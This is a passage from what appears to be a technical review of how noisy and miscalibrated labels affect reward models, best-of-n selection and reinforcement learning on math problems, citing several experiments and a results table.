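To test the effect on selection, Wu generated 64 responses to each of 200 prompts, used each reward model to select the best, and measured the quality of the selected responses with the cleanly trained model. Gains shrank as the share of swaps rose, and at 50% the selected responses were no better than random ones. The corrupted models' own scores still rose with the number of candidates, so a developer watching only those scores would see steady improvement. Even the cleanly trained model was trained on noisy labels, since 50 people in a separate part of the study agreed with the dataset's labels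 only 56.1% of the time.

Aouad and colleagues used a different kind of wrong label, with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward. They generated 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts and paired them to make 300,000 pairs. In one condition, the response with the higher true reward always won. In the other, they drew each winner at random with the Bradley-Terry probability, so 33.6% of the labels differed from those in the first condition. They then trained reward models of up to 4 billion parameters and measured the true reward of the responses these models selected.

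These noisy labels were calibrated, even though their 33.6% figure sounds worse than Wu's 30%. Like the randomly drawn hard labels in the previous section, they lead to the correct margins on average. The noise-free labels were miscalibrated because they replaced every probability with 0 or 1.

With both noise-free and noisy labels, the best true reward rose roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. For the smallest model, this curve explained 99.2% of the variation with noise-free labels and 95.1% with noisy ones. These percentages measure fit to the curve, not the reward lost to noise. Because the study searched for the best number of candidates, or the best β, for each reward model, multiplying all of a model's margins by one factor would have made almost no difference to its result. The experiment supports the idea that random errors in otherwise calibrated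 labels average out over many comparisons, but it doesn't test a judge whose probabilities are systematically too high.

### Reinforcement learning with a better-calibrated judge

Agnihotri and Kapoor followed calibration all the way to a trained model, although with rewards for correct answers instead of preferences. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on 5,584 mathematics problems for 100 steps and changed only the reward between runs. The decision model or the token judge supplied the probability that an answer was correct, and that probability was the reward. The other runs used random rewards or an answer key. The table gives accuracy on MATH500, a separate set of 500 problems, and each judge's ECE on the 25,600 answers written during training:

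| Reward | Accuracy | ECE during training |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 72.2% | – |
| Random | 72.8% | – |
| Token judge | 75.5% | 0.141 |
| Decision model | 76.8% | 0.074 |
| Answer key | 76.9% | – |

The decision model had about half the token judge's calibration error, but the resulting models differed by only 1.3 percentage points in accuracy. The 95% interval runs from −0.5 to 3.1, so the data are consistent with no difference. Each reward had only one training run, so the interval doesn't include variation between random seeds. Re-evaluating one saved model changed its accuracy by almost a point, from 74.85% to 73.90%. Agnihotri and Kapoor make no claim about which judge trains the better model.

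Even a clear difference wouldn't have shown that calibration caused it. Both judges were calibrated with Platt scaling on the same 1,024 answers, so the experiment didn't compare a calibrated judge with an uncalibrated one. The decision model also ranked answers better: when only one of eight answers to a problem was correct, it gave that answer the highest reward 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the token judge.

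The training method also limits how much calibration can matter. It samples eight answers to each problem and subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, so an error that lowers all eight rewards equally cancels out. Both judges' rewards were too low on average, mainly because they undervalued correct answers. This narrows the gap between right and wrong answers, which weakens each update but still pushes the model in the right direction. In 57% of the groups, all eight answers were right or all eight were wrong, so neither judge's rewards could add much useful information.

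In a second experiment, Agnihotri and Kapoor trained for 50 steps on the 1,758 problems that the starting model mostly failed, where the decision model was overconfident. The judge-based reward also gave partial credit for the steps before the first error. Correct answers earned 0.73 on average and wrong ones 0.41, compared with 1 and 0 under the answer key. The resulting model scored 74.1% on MATH500, while the model trained with the answer key scored 75.3%, a difference that could be due to chance. Agnihotri and Kapoor attribute the shortfall to overconfidence and suggest recalibrating on about 100 hard answers. Recalibrating with an increasing function would change the gaps between rewards, but a wrong answer that the judge rated as more likely to be right than a correct one would still be rated higher. Partial credit also narrowed the gap between the rewards for correct and wrong answers,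 independently of overconfidence, so the cause of the shortfall remains uncertain.

*Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) measured the expected calibration error (ECE) of existing reward models on RewardBench 2, where each model picks the best of four responses. Well-calibrated models tended to be accurate too, but the relationship was imperfect. The study can't show that better-calibrated training labels would have made any of these models more accurate, because the models also differ in other ways.

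No published experiment appears to have varied only the calibration of a judge's labels and then measured the reward model. The only human labels this test would need are an ordinary calibration sample and a held-out set. Using the same judge and pairs throughout, the developer would train one reward model on labels with the fitted temperature, others on labels with half and twice that temperature, and another on labels with an added length-dependent error. If the derivation holds, changing the temperature should alter the margins but hardly affect best-of-n selection, while the length error should make selection worse even if those labels have a lower ECE.
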